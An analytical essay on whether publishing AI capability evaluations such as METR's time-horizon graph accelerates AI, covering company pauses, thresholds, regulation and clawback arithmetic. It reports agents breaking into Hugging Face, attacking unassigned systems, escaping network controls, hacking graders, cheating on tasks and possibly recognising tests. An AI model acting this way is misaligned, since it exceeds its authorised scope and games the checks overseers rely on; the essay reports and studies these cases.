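| OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that fell short of the new security rules | The suspected Critical threshold | From 7 August, with many workloads still on hold on 18 August |
| Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Two incidents reported in late July | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training got past network controls on 20 September | 11 days |

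Only the fourth of these had a capability threshold as its sole cause. Incidents caused or contributed to the rest, and also led to some of the most expensive changes. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that they could return only after meeting set security criteria. According to IT之家, by November OpenAI had cut its frontier models' training environments off from the live internet and built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

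The Hugging Face break-in also exposed a gap in the thresholds themselves. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet designated any model Critical. The framework restricts deployment of models at the High level, but these agents were taking a test inside the company. OpenAI believes the attack would have been prevented by safeguards that it was already applying for customers but was not using in the test. Soares's warning that evaluations might miss the real problems fits this case fairly well, since the danger arose from the evaluation itself.

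Anthropic's incidents had a similar origin. Its models were deliberately running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test, and in one case an outside evaluator had set up the test environment wrongly. Testers often have to remove safeguards to see what a model can do, so capability evaluations carry a risk of harm that Cotra and Christiano did not emphasise in 2023, when models were much less able to do damage during a test.

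Measurement still influenced these decisions in some ways. OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from the original hacking test into a new test of whether a model will attack the surrounding computer systems when it can't solve its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the simulated tests, while Astra never did. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Those tests measured how the model tends to behave, however, while Cotra and Christiano's argument rests on tests of what models can do.

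The companies have continued to slow down even though no threshold required it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable. The pause is evidence that companies will accept real delays when they are worried enough, but it is weaker evidence for the third premise, because a company can end a discretionary pause whenever it chooses.

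### What the tests can establish

A threshold is hard to enforce if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's models, for example, now pass most of its quick and easy biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but a pass isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, which was inconclusive too. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results come in.

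Hacking is easier to test because a tester can let the model attempt something very close to a real attack. Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. These results are much harder to dispute than a score on a biology quiz, which may be why the clearest case of a threshold changing a company's conduct concerns hacking.

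General measures of ability can also be unreliable. METR considers time horizons above about 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that range. A developer that wanted to add safeguards when its models could do 40-hour tasks would therefore need a different test. The scoring of cheating adds more uncertainty. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours when they were left out, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which amounts to a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. A rule based on time horizons would need to specify in advance how to score cheating.

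Anthropic has had a similar difficulty with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It sensibly published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Two months later it had to clarify the threshold's wording, because "two years of progress in one" could mean that AI capabilities advance twice as fast, as Anthropic intended, or only that researchers become twice as productive.

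Weak elicitation makes the results even less reliable. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or try several times and keep the best answer. It still thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. In one domain, its tests also weren't designed to show the sixfold margin of effective compute that its policy required, so it relied on rough predictions and concluded that the danger was minimal. Those conclusions may have been correct for the models of the time, but the tests couldn't establish them. Anthropic then removed the sixfold figure from its policy because the science wasn't mature enough to determine how large the margin should be.

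Even thorough testing can underestimate what an attacker could do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but may not match a government with large resources and secret expertise. Giving evaluators access to the model that outsiders lack can partly make up for this. But that advantage disappears if someone steals the weights, so any safety argument that relies on it holds only if the developer keeps the weights secure.

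Models may also be increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests, so Anthropic's 2026 policy does not guarantee that its safety arguments on sabotage will hold. For the same reason, Astra's perfect record in OpenAI's simulated attacks could mean either that it respects limits better than its predecessor or that it is better at recognising a test. The policy adds that AI systems might come to do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, in which case people should treat the evidence itself as suspect.

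These weaknesses don't all favour Soares. When Anthropic was unsure whether its models had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway, and OpenAI began restricting Astra when it only suspected that the model was Critical. A developer that treats doubt as a reason for caution can manage with imperfect tests, at least while the safeguards aren't too burdensome. An uncertain test result is much less useful for persuading a rival or a government to accept a burdensome pause.

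### What the law requires

Laws could make precautions less dependent on what each company is willing to do. The EU's AI Act comes closest to a capability gate. If a general-purpose model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, its developer must test it, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require a company to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, and fine the developer.

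However, the Act does not specify which safeguards a model with a particular ability needs. A voluntary code of practice fills part of this gap. Developers that sign it define levels of risk by what their models can do, and agree to continue only if they judge the risk acceptable. So in the EU, a measured capability can lead to a legal duty to act, but developers still largely decide where the threshold lies.

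California's SB 53 relies more heavily on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the thresholds at which they consider a model's capabilities dangerous. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish such frameworks. As Lawfare notes, both laws apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so whether a company has these duties depends on its size rather than on a test result.

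California can therefore hold a company to its own threshold, but the company chooses the threshold and can revise it if it publishes and explains the change. Such a legal duty would not have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its pledge to pause. Anthropic also meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, so the promises in its scaling policy may not be legally binding. Disclosure still has some value, because critics can see when a company weakens a commitment and ask it why.

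Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would go further. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and give outside evaluators much the same access to companies that employees have. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves, and pace the most advanced development more generally. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators, and in September the White House and several leading companies signed a voluntary accord that advocates similar steps. If a legislature adopted the speed limits, a company could no longer drop them because a rival was catching up, although regulators would still need a way to tell when self-improvement had gone too far.

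Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, doubts that even Anthropic's best practices would be enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Amodei has to believe that competent engineering and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but he considers the industry's highest standards woefully inadequate for the much more capable systems that companies are racing to build.

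## What is lost when powerful AI arrives earlier

Mowshowitz is worried about systems that don't exist yet, so their timing matters. Safeguards that would be inadequate in 2027 might be adequate by 2032 if people spend the intervening years improving them. This is why Cotra and Christiano count acceleration as a harm, though Christiano thought the harm was smaller than it looks because part of the lost time is regained later.

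### What people would do with the time

Readiness is how well people could prevent or contain the harm that AI of a given ability might do. It includes technical safety, security, law, and institutions that can respond. Extra time improves all of these, though at very different rates.

Technical safety is the knowledge of how to train a model that does what its developers intend, and how to notice when it doesn't. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would spend extra time on testing, aligning models with human values, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* gives a longer list, including stronger ways of controlling AI systems, outside audits of individual incidents, and a much better science of how AI behaviour develops.

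Even a few weeks' delay can allow a good deal of security work. Anthropic postponed pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Many of these issues were probably minor.

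Law takes much longer. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a full day to greet another tree. In the four years before the essay, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Few legislatures pass and revise a major law in that time.

Much of society's response to powerful AI happens outside the law. Banks must repair vulnerable software, for example, and health services must plan for engineered diseases. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that companies may have to pace development to give society time "to harden around these new capability levels". People can do some of this hardening in advance, but they learn much of it by living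 with the systems. Edward Hughes, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from employees of AI companies, commented that society has to understand how large numbers of people use advanced AI together, which takes time.

### The plain case against acceleration

If society does some of this preparation each day, then AI arriving a day sooner means a day less of preparation. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a short post, makes roughly this argument. It warns that enormous technological change in a very short time could strain social infrastructure that is already fragile, and it argues for slowing down a bit so that people can adapt.

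Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, took a similar view in the 2023 discussion of Cotra's plan. He was fairly confident that slowing down is good, and he wasn't persuaded by arguments that present-day humanity is better suited to handle the transition. If those arguments were right, delay could be harmful. One such argument is that only a few companies can build the most advanced AI today, and a delay would let in many more. If the present has no such advantage, extra time to prepare is simply a gain. Although Habryka disliked acceleration, he also wanted people to talk openly about the risk of extinction.

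### Overhang and clawback

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists, among opinions its author had heard, the claim that fast progress is better for safety. Christiano makes a related but more careful argument about overhangs, which he called "dry tinder". An overhang is unused potential for progress that a small later investment could release quickly. In 2023 companies were investing billions of dollars in larger language models. If they were investing only millions in agents, and agents mattered a lot for overall performance, someone could later produce a sudden jump in ability quite cheaply.

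Investing in agents now would use up the easy improvements, so progress would be slower when the larger investment came. The clawback is the fraction of the acceleration now that this later slowdown cancels. Christiano guessed it was 0.5 for agents, but was sympathetic to estimates anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

He also thought that a day with very powerful AI systems is worth more for preparation than a day now, probably about twice as much and in many cases far more. Researchers can study dangerous behaviour in the laboratory once models show it, and he expected many more people to be working on the problem by then. He expected the value of a day of policy work to rise even faster. He thought one extra day in 2023 was already much better for policy than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value to double several more times.

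Suppose dangerous AI is 1,000 days away, and a day in the second half of that period is worth two in the first. The whole period is then worth 500 + 2 × 500 = 1,500 present-day days. Now suppose a burst of investment takes 10 days off the first half, and a clawback of 0.5 adds half of them back to the second. Dangerous AI arrives five days sooner, after 995 days, but the time before it is still worth 490 + 2 × 505 = 1,500 present-day days.

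If the clawback is *c* and a later day is worth *r* times a day now, one day of acceleration changes the total by *rc* − 1. With Christiano's guesses of *c* = 0.5 and *r* = 2, the change is zero. Over his range for *c*, it runs from −1, a full day lost, to +0.8. Acceleration breaks even when *c* = 1/*r*, so less time has to be recovered if later time is more valuable.

The clawback can also be negative. Christiano pointed out that it must average zero over all kinds of progress, because speeding everything up by one day brings powerful AI one day closer. He thought it was probably positive for software and for investment specific to machine learning, and well below zero for more and better computing hardware. It tends to be negative in areas that already receive heavy investment, because they are harder to expand later. The table gives the change in the total for several values of the clawback.

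| Clawback | A later day is worth the same | Worth twice as much | Worth four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Christiano himself treats the numbers as rough. Elsewhere in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* he writes that speeding up by one day and getting back half a day later would probably be a good trade, which is true only if a later day is worth more than twice as much as an earlier one. For published measurements, the loss depends on where the money they attract goes. Investors who read a striking test result might fund better agents, but they might equally fund chip factories, which would make the loss greater than the simple case implies.

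Christiano thought that acceleration in general had once been good. He thought risk would have been lower if humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with a larger research community and more computers, though worse ones. Further progress would then have been slower and easier to regulate, because a developer could no longer improve its models just by spending much more. By 2023 he considered acceleration negative in expectation, because society was working much harder to understand the AI it already had, and the industry was already on course to scale up by another factor of 100,000 distressingly quickly. His estimate of zero therefore applies to language-model agents, which are a favourable case, and the ordinary case is worse.

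### Whether the time comes back

An obvious objection to clawback is that early success can bring in customers, researchers and factories, which then speed up later work as well. Christiano addressed it and admitted that the question was not straightforward. He thought, but gave no data to show, that both theory and the previous ten years of AI strongly supported the opposite conclusion.

Conjecture, an AI safety company, attacked the idea of an overhang more directly. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that there is no clear line between using up an overhang and discovering new capabilities, so anyone who does the first is also doing the second. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers by having the model write out its reasoning. A small circle of people knew the trick for a few years before it became widely known, and developers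 then trained their models to do it. Conjecture thinks this delay slowed progress drastically. But Christiano thought the trick, which several people had found independently within two months of GPT-3's release, had failed to spread because few people had access to the model and the trick didn't yet work very well. If he is right, keeping quiet about the trick made little difference, and the improvement would have come when the models were good enough.

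A forum commenter argued that practice with agents uses up easy gains but also teaches people to build agents, so they can make better use of each stronger model as soon as it appears. The commenter granted that people who started later would learn faster, since they would have stronger models to learn from. Early practice would still lower the clawback, though not necessarily to zero.

AI systems that help build their successors are the hardest case. Amodei believes that progress has been drastically faster since the summer of 2026 for this reason, although Epoch AI measurements cited by IFP showed no acceleration as of August. The Straits Times reports that in November METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Christiano had considered this possibility and expected its effects to cancel. If AI doubles the speed of later work, only half as much time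 comes back, but twice as much gets done each day. With his guesses, the clawback falls to 0.25 and a later day is worth four days now, so the total is still zero. But this assumes that AI speeds up safety work as much as everything else. Laws and public institutions are especially unlikely to speed up that much. If AI helps only with building stronger models, a later day is still worth two days now, and the total becomes −0.5.

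Some recent evidence suggests that changing one input has little effect on when powerful AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's modelling of Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training. The median estimate is that dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, because the company's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. By the median estimate, about 94% of the delay disappears. If bringing a training run forward works the same way in reverse, its clawback is higher than Christiano's upper figure of 0.9. But the offsetting change would come within months, when a day is worth little more than it is now, so neither the delay nor the acceleration would change the total much. The model covers one company's schedule, so it provides little evidence about investment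 that expands the whole industry.

The calculation also assumes that no catastrophe happens before the time is returned. Another commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that the calculation works only if the next big jump in ability is very unlikely to be catastrophic, and wasn't sure that it is. If the jump has a 20% chance of being catastrophic, the expected value of the returned time falls from 1 to 0.8, and a day of acceleration leads to a net loss of 0.2 days even on Christiano's other guesses.

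This objection has become stronger since 2023. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the dangerous period is that close, a day now is worth almost as much as a day later, so acceleration is a loss unless almost all the lost time comes back. Christiano's reply was therefore reasonable in 2023, but it gets weaker as the danger gets closer, and it was probably a poor defence of acceleration by the end of 2026.

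Amodei does support Christiano on one point. He thinks the earlier proposals to pause made little sense because the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* notes that neither he nor Altman signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause. Both men run companies that such a pause would have held back, so they have a stake in the question. Still, it is hard to deny that researchers can learn more about dangerous agents now that they have real ones to study.

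### Whether agents are a safer route

Christiano had a separate reason not to fear faster progress on agents. He thought that agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, for the following reasons:

- An agent works through steps that people can understand, and the underlying model chooses each step roughly as a person would, so it would avoid a plan that people consider unacceptable.
- Better agents let developers reach a given level of ability with weaker models. He expected weaker models to be less likely to deceive their developers during training.
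- Developers don't need to give an agent a measurable goal, so there is less danger of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. He thought agents might become as useful as humans before any serious reward hacking appeared.

Habryka, the forum commenter, expected developers to train agents end to end instead, using reinforcement learning that rewards a model for the final result. Such training doesn't specifically reward planning in steps that people can follow, and he predicted that the model's written reasoning would become a less faithful record of how it reached its decisions. Christiano replied that end-to-end training would improve agents' performance marginally at most. He expected the larger gains to come from written reasoning and tool use, and offered to bet on it.

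Habryka was closer to the truth about training. Since late 2024, leading developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, often on mathematical and programming tasks where a program can check the final answer. They don't publish full details of how they train their agents, but the runs that OpenAI paused in the summer of 2026 were reinforcement learning runs, and a company would be unlikely to plan very large ones if they made only a marginal difference. Christiano preferred to reward a model according to an overseer's opinion of each action, regardless of what the action led to. He thought this was about as safe as training a model to imitate people.

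The agents' behaviour also counts against Christiano's premise. The ones that broke into Hugging Face attacked computers they had not been told to attack and tried to hack their grader, and cheating is now common enough to distort METR's time horizon estimates. Serious reward hacking came sooner than Christiano expected, while agents were still much worse than people at many kinds of work.

His other prediction was more accurate. He would have bet that the gaps would widen between a model's snap judgements, its performance when it reasons in writing, and its performance with tools. Today's agents depend on both writing and tools, and some of what they write is still informative. OpenAI reported that its models had concluded that Hugging Face might host solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The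 company presumably learned this from the models' written reasoning, which therefore helped investigators explain the attack afterwards, but nobody stopped the agents in time.

Christiano was also comparing equally capable systems. One that combines a good agent design with a small model may well be safer than one that relies on a bigger model alone. But developers improved the designs and the models together, so the world got more capable systems rather than small models with good agent designs. One commenter had pointed out that if agents were clearly the easiest route to powerful AI, there was little reason to encourage them.

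Christiano conceded that agents might bring new dangers as large as the old ones, but wrote that he would then be even keener to explore them early, before the underlying models became stronger. The break-in gives this some support, since companies learned a good deal from it and it did fairly little harm. This is a reason to test agents early under tight control, but it doesn't show that faster progress on them is safe.

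### What developers say time is worth

The signatories of the July letter wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, though they didn't ask for a slowdown. They added that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the tools to slow down together don't exist. Even people who doubt they will use the option to slow down can value having it. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Another signatory, Matthew Rahtz, also of Google, had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities and still found the recent pace a shock, which suggests that people who measure capabilities won't necessarily see what is coming.

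Amodei believes that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability, and developers used the time to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He doesn't explain how he arrived at that figure. Lifland disagrees, and thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, even if AI helps with the safety research. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary as well.

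The disagreement affects how much a single day matters. Suppose researchers will learn to build very capable AI safely within the next two years, and every day is equally likely. If the AI would otherwise arrive within that period, each day of delay adds about 0.14 percentage points to the chance that the knowledge comes first. If the period is ten years instead, a day adds only about 0.03 points. Someone who thinks the problem is very hard therefore wants far more time than Amodei does, but has less reason to worry about losing any particular day. The value of a day matters here because publication may speed up AI by days or weeks.

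Companies' willingness to delay their own progress also suggests how much they value extra time. In November Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions.

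Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, can hardly find words for how little Anthropic offers to slow down. He optimistically assumes six more generations of Claude once AI systems are rapidly improving themselves, so waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days. He had earlier compared the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50, but now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. But a company that waits alone bears the whole burden of the delay while its rivals carry on, so Anthropic's 14 days probably understate how long a delay it would think worthwhile if everyone waited.

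### What delay costs

Delaying powerful AI also means that people die whom it could have saved. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI would prevent one in ten of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 6 million more deaths, or about 0.07% of the people now alive. If we count only people now alive and treat every death equally, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.07 percentage points. If AI would prevent every death, the threshold is about 0.7 points.

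Those bars are low for anyone who shares Amodei's view of what a year or two could achieve, but high for someone who thinks extinction very unlikely or doubts that people would use the time well. Some contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum argue that the case for delay is much weaker without speculation about the very distant future. Someone who cares about future generations as well as the living will accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk, because extinction would also prevent all the lives that might have followed.

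Attempts to slow down can also make society less safe. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) is most concerned that international restraint would tend to concentrate power and centralise AI development, and that it could unwisely give ground to authoritarian governments. It also raises concerns about a backlash against badly designed restrictions and, like Christiano, about an overhang that builds up during the restraint and is then released on a society that hasn't adapted. It still argues that people should try hard to put themselves in a position to restrain AI development.

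Politics could prevent a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

If everyone slowed down together, no country would gain an advantage, but cures would still be delayed. Zvi Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would, then rivals are his real objection to a pause, and if not, he thinks AI's benefits are worth the remaining risk even without a race. Anyone who would reject such a pause for that reason should also see less harm in acceleration, and so has less reason to object to publishing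 measurements that cause it.

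## Whether published measurements have sped AI up

The harm of powerful AI arriving earlier counts against publishing measurements only if publication speeds its arrival. It could do so if investors put in more money after seeing a striking result, researchers used a benchmark as a target, or developers learned a better way to build an agent from the details of an evaluation.

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano expected most of the effect to come by the first route. He thought language models had improved mainly because developers made them larger and more efficient, which hadn't required detailed knowledge of what the models could do. He was also sceptical of large claims about acceleration in general, because progress depends on researchers, hardware, funding, customers and good ideas, so most single influences can only be small. He often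 felt that the effects people feared from new researchers, media attention or a popular product added up to far more than the whole variation in the pace of progress.

### Why Christiano expected a small effect

Christiano thought the people most responsible for speeding AI up would learn the least from published results, since they already know the models well. But people can be wrong about AI even when they use it at work. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a *New York Times* article by Kevin Roose reprinted in The Star, describes a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Software developers in the trial believed AI coding tools made them about 20% faster, but the tools made them 19% slower. METR's follow-up in early 2026 estimated a real gain of about 20%. The METR researcher David Rein told Filan (2026), in *47*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that even METR's staff disagree about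 how good current systems are.

So insiders can learn something from measurement. But the developers in the trial were using AI rather than building it, and they had expected too much of it. Such a result might help a company improve its product but is unlikely to bring in much new money.

Christiano also thought that enthusiasm had diminishing returns. By 2023 many people were already scaling AI up as fast as they could and were short of computing power, money and trained scientists, so exciting a few more people would add less than it once had. He expected policy to respond more strongly, because it depends on consensus and clarity. The objection is that money relieves some of these shortages. Companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, so enthusiasm could still raise far more money than it had by 2023. Hardware is also the kind of spending that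 Christiano thought least likely to slow progress later.

Outsiders have the most to learn from published results, but some of them are investors. A clear graph helps fund managers for the same reason it helps legislators, and fund managers can act on it sooner.

### Targets and methods

In the second route, a developer uses a benchmark to find out where its model fails. In one forum discussion, a participant who doubted that benchmarks were safety work pointed out that a test of AI research ability is very useful to someone building an AI to do research. Others replied that the leading companies have plenty of internal benchmarks, so a public one mainly helps everyone else. Rein's account of METR's choices partly supports this reply. METR tests software skills because they matter for the risks it fears, they are easy to score, and developers were already concentrating on them before the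 benchmark could influence their priorities.

A company could still train its models specifically to score well on the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Descriptions of the tasks were public, and most in this range were hacking contests or machine learning problems. A company could therefore commission similar exercises for training, and solving even one or two more of the 14 tasks would raise its score considerably. The post doesn't claim that any company did this on purpose. It notes that companies have other reasons to train these skills, and that OpenAI openly did so for its Codex programming models. Such training could raise the score more than it raises general ability, in which case it would distort the measurement more than it sped up AI.

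The third route worried ARC Evals. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the four simple agents that attempted the team's 12 tasks on autonomous replication, but the team withheld the transcripts and the details of the agents' design. One reader of Christiano's essay feared that this kind of analysis might unexpectedly lead to a large improvement on the best existing systems, and wanted evaluators to be ready to reconsider sharing if it did.

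Christiano doubted that the ideas behind chain-of-thought prompting and AI agents depend much on any one publication. Tools for building agents, such as LangChain and AutoGPT, became popular before they worked well, and several people developed similar ones independently. He expected the detailed work of fitting a model to a particular product to matter more than general tricks.

OpenAI published many of the settings it used to train GPT-3, and the research group EleutherAI based the settings for its own model, GPT-NeoX-20B, on them. A researcher who studied how GPT-3's methods spread guessed that this saved EleutherAI about two weeks, with a 90% range from zero to six weeks. The case is only roughly comparable to publishing an ordinary evaluation, the details of which would probably save a company at the frontier less time. Training settings are more directly useful to a developer than a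 description of how an agent failed a test, and EleutherAI was following a model that already existed.

### How METR makes its graph

The first route is the hardest to dismiss, and METR's time-horizon graph is the best case for testing it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the graph in March. Earlier benchmarks each covered a narrow range of difficulty, so researchers had to compare progress on an easy test from 2017 with progress on a much harder one from 2025. METR wanted a single scale for the whole period.

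The measurement of AI time horizons began with a collection of tasks of very different lengths. One of the shortest, picking which of several files probably contains a password, takes a person a few seconds. A medium-length task is to write 20 or 30 lines of code that process a small table of data. One of the longest, repairing a neural network whose internal representation of words someone has scrambled, takes a machine learning engineer about eight hours. By 2026 the collection had 228 tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

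METR paid people with relevant expertise to attempt many of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow attempt wouldn't dominate the result. For tasks without reliable times, it used estimates. AI agents then attempted the same tasks, and METR fitted a curve relating each model's chance of success to the length of the task. The odds of success on a task of length *t* are (*h*/*t*)^*k*, where *h* is the model's time horizon and *k* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model completes half of two-hour tasks, two-thirds of one-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks.

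The graph plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. A model's horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it isn't how long an agent can work on its own.

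METR's results look much more striking in hours than as percentages. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* noted that Claude Opus 4.5 had completed about 75% of METR's tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and the older model o3 about 66%. Opus 4.5's time horizon, however, was roughly double GPT-5's and triple o3's. If METR had plotted the percentages, the commenter suggested, sceptics could have asked why a year of enormous spending had gained only ten points. There is a good reason to use hours, since people understand them better than a percentage of an unfamiliar test, but the choice probably also made the graph more persuasive to investors.

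### Who used the graph

Investors did notice the measurements. In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia told company founders in their essay *2026* that "if there's one exponential curve to bet on", it is the performance of agents on long tasks. They extended METR's seven-month doubling and projected that agents would reliably do a day's work by 2028, a year's work by 2034 and a century's by 2037.

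The essay shows that METR's work reached investors, but it is weaker evidence that the graph changed their decisions. Grady and Huang also relied on products they could see, especially Claude Code and other programming agents, which they thought had crossed an important threshold in the previous few weeks. They also used the slower of METR's two trends. The faster one, a four-month doubling, would have taken agents from the half-hour of reliable work that Grady and Huang credited them with to a full working day in 2027. They might well have written much the same essay without METR.

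According to The Star, OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time-horizon scores, and it may be only a slight exaggeration to say that METR's graph of those scores is holding up the world's stock markets. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon had made a similar remark in November 2025. Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, wrote that the graph dominates discussion among people who think AI is the most important technology of their lifetime. After METR added Anthropic's Mythos to the graph in May 2026, alarmed posts spread across social media, and Marcus tried to calm people in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

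The graph also reached people who were worried about AI or in a position to regulate it. It was an input to the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project about the rapid automation of AI research. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* reports that the forecast has reached millions of people, including the US Vice President. But METR (2026) warned that the AI Futures Project's model is highly sensitive to how sharply growth in time horizons speeds up in future, on which there is little data. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, has cited the graph in a call for stronger safeguards.

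Much of this influence came from uncertain numbers. METR put Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark isn't designed well enough for the role it has acquired. If he is right, the trade-off between sharing knowledge and speeding AI up is worse, because a misleading graph can still attract money but is a poor guide to precautions.

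### The comparison with Moore's law

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (June 2026), by a researcher who had made one of METR's tasks, is the most direct attack on this kind of work. The researcher, who is now less proud of having worked on general capability evaluations, asks whose decisions the graph informs. The graph helps safety researchers plan, but the most widely read writing about it puts little emphasis on safety, and the author thinks Sequoia's endorsement is hard to offset. AI companies, their investors and their suppliers gain from automating work, while everyone else bears much of the risk. Information that is more useful to the first group therefore shifts power away from the public.

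The author thinks the best counterargument is that governments also learn from the graph, and accepts that governments are probably better aligned with their citizens than private companies are. The author still concludes, with some uncertainty, that work like the graph increases the risk of catastrophe.

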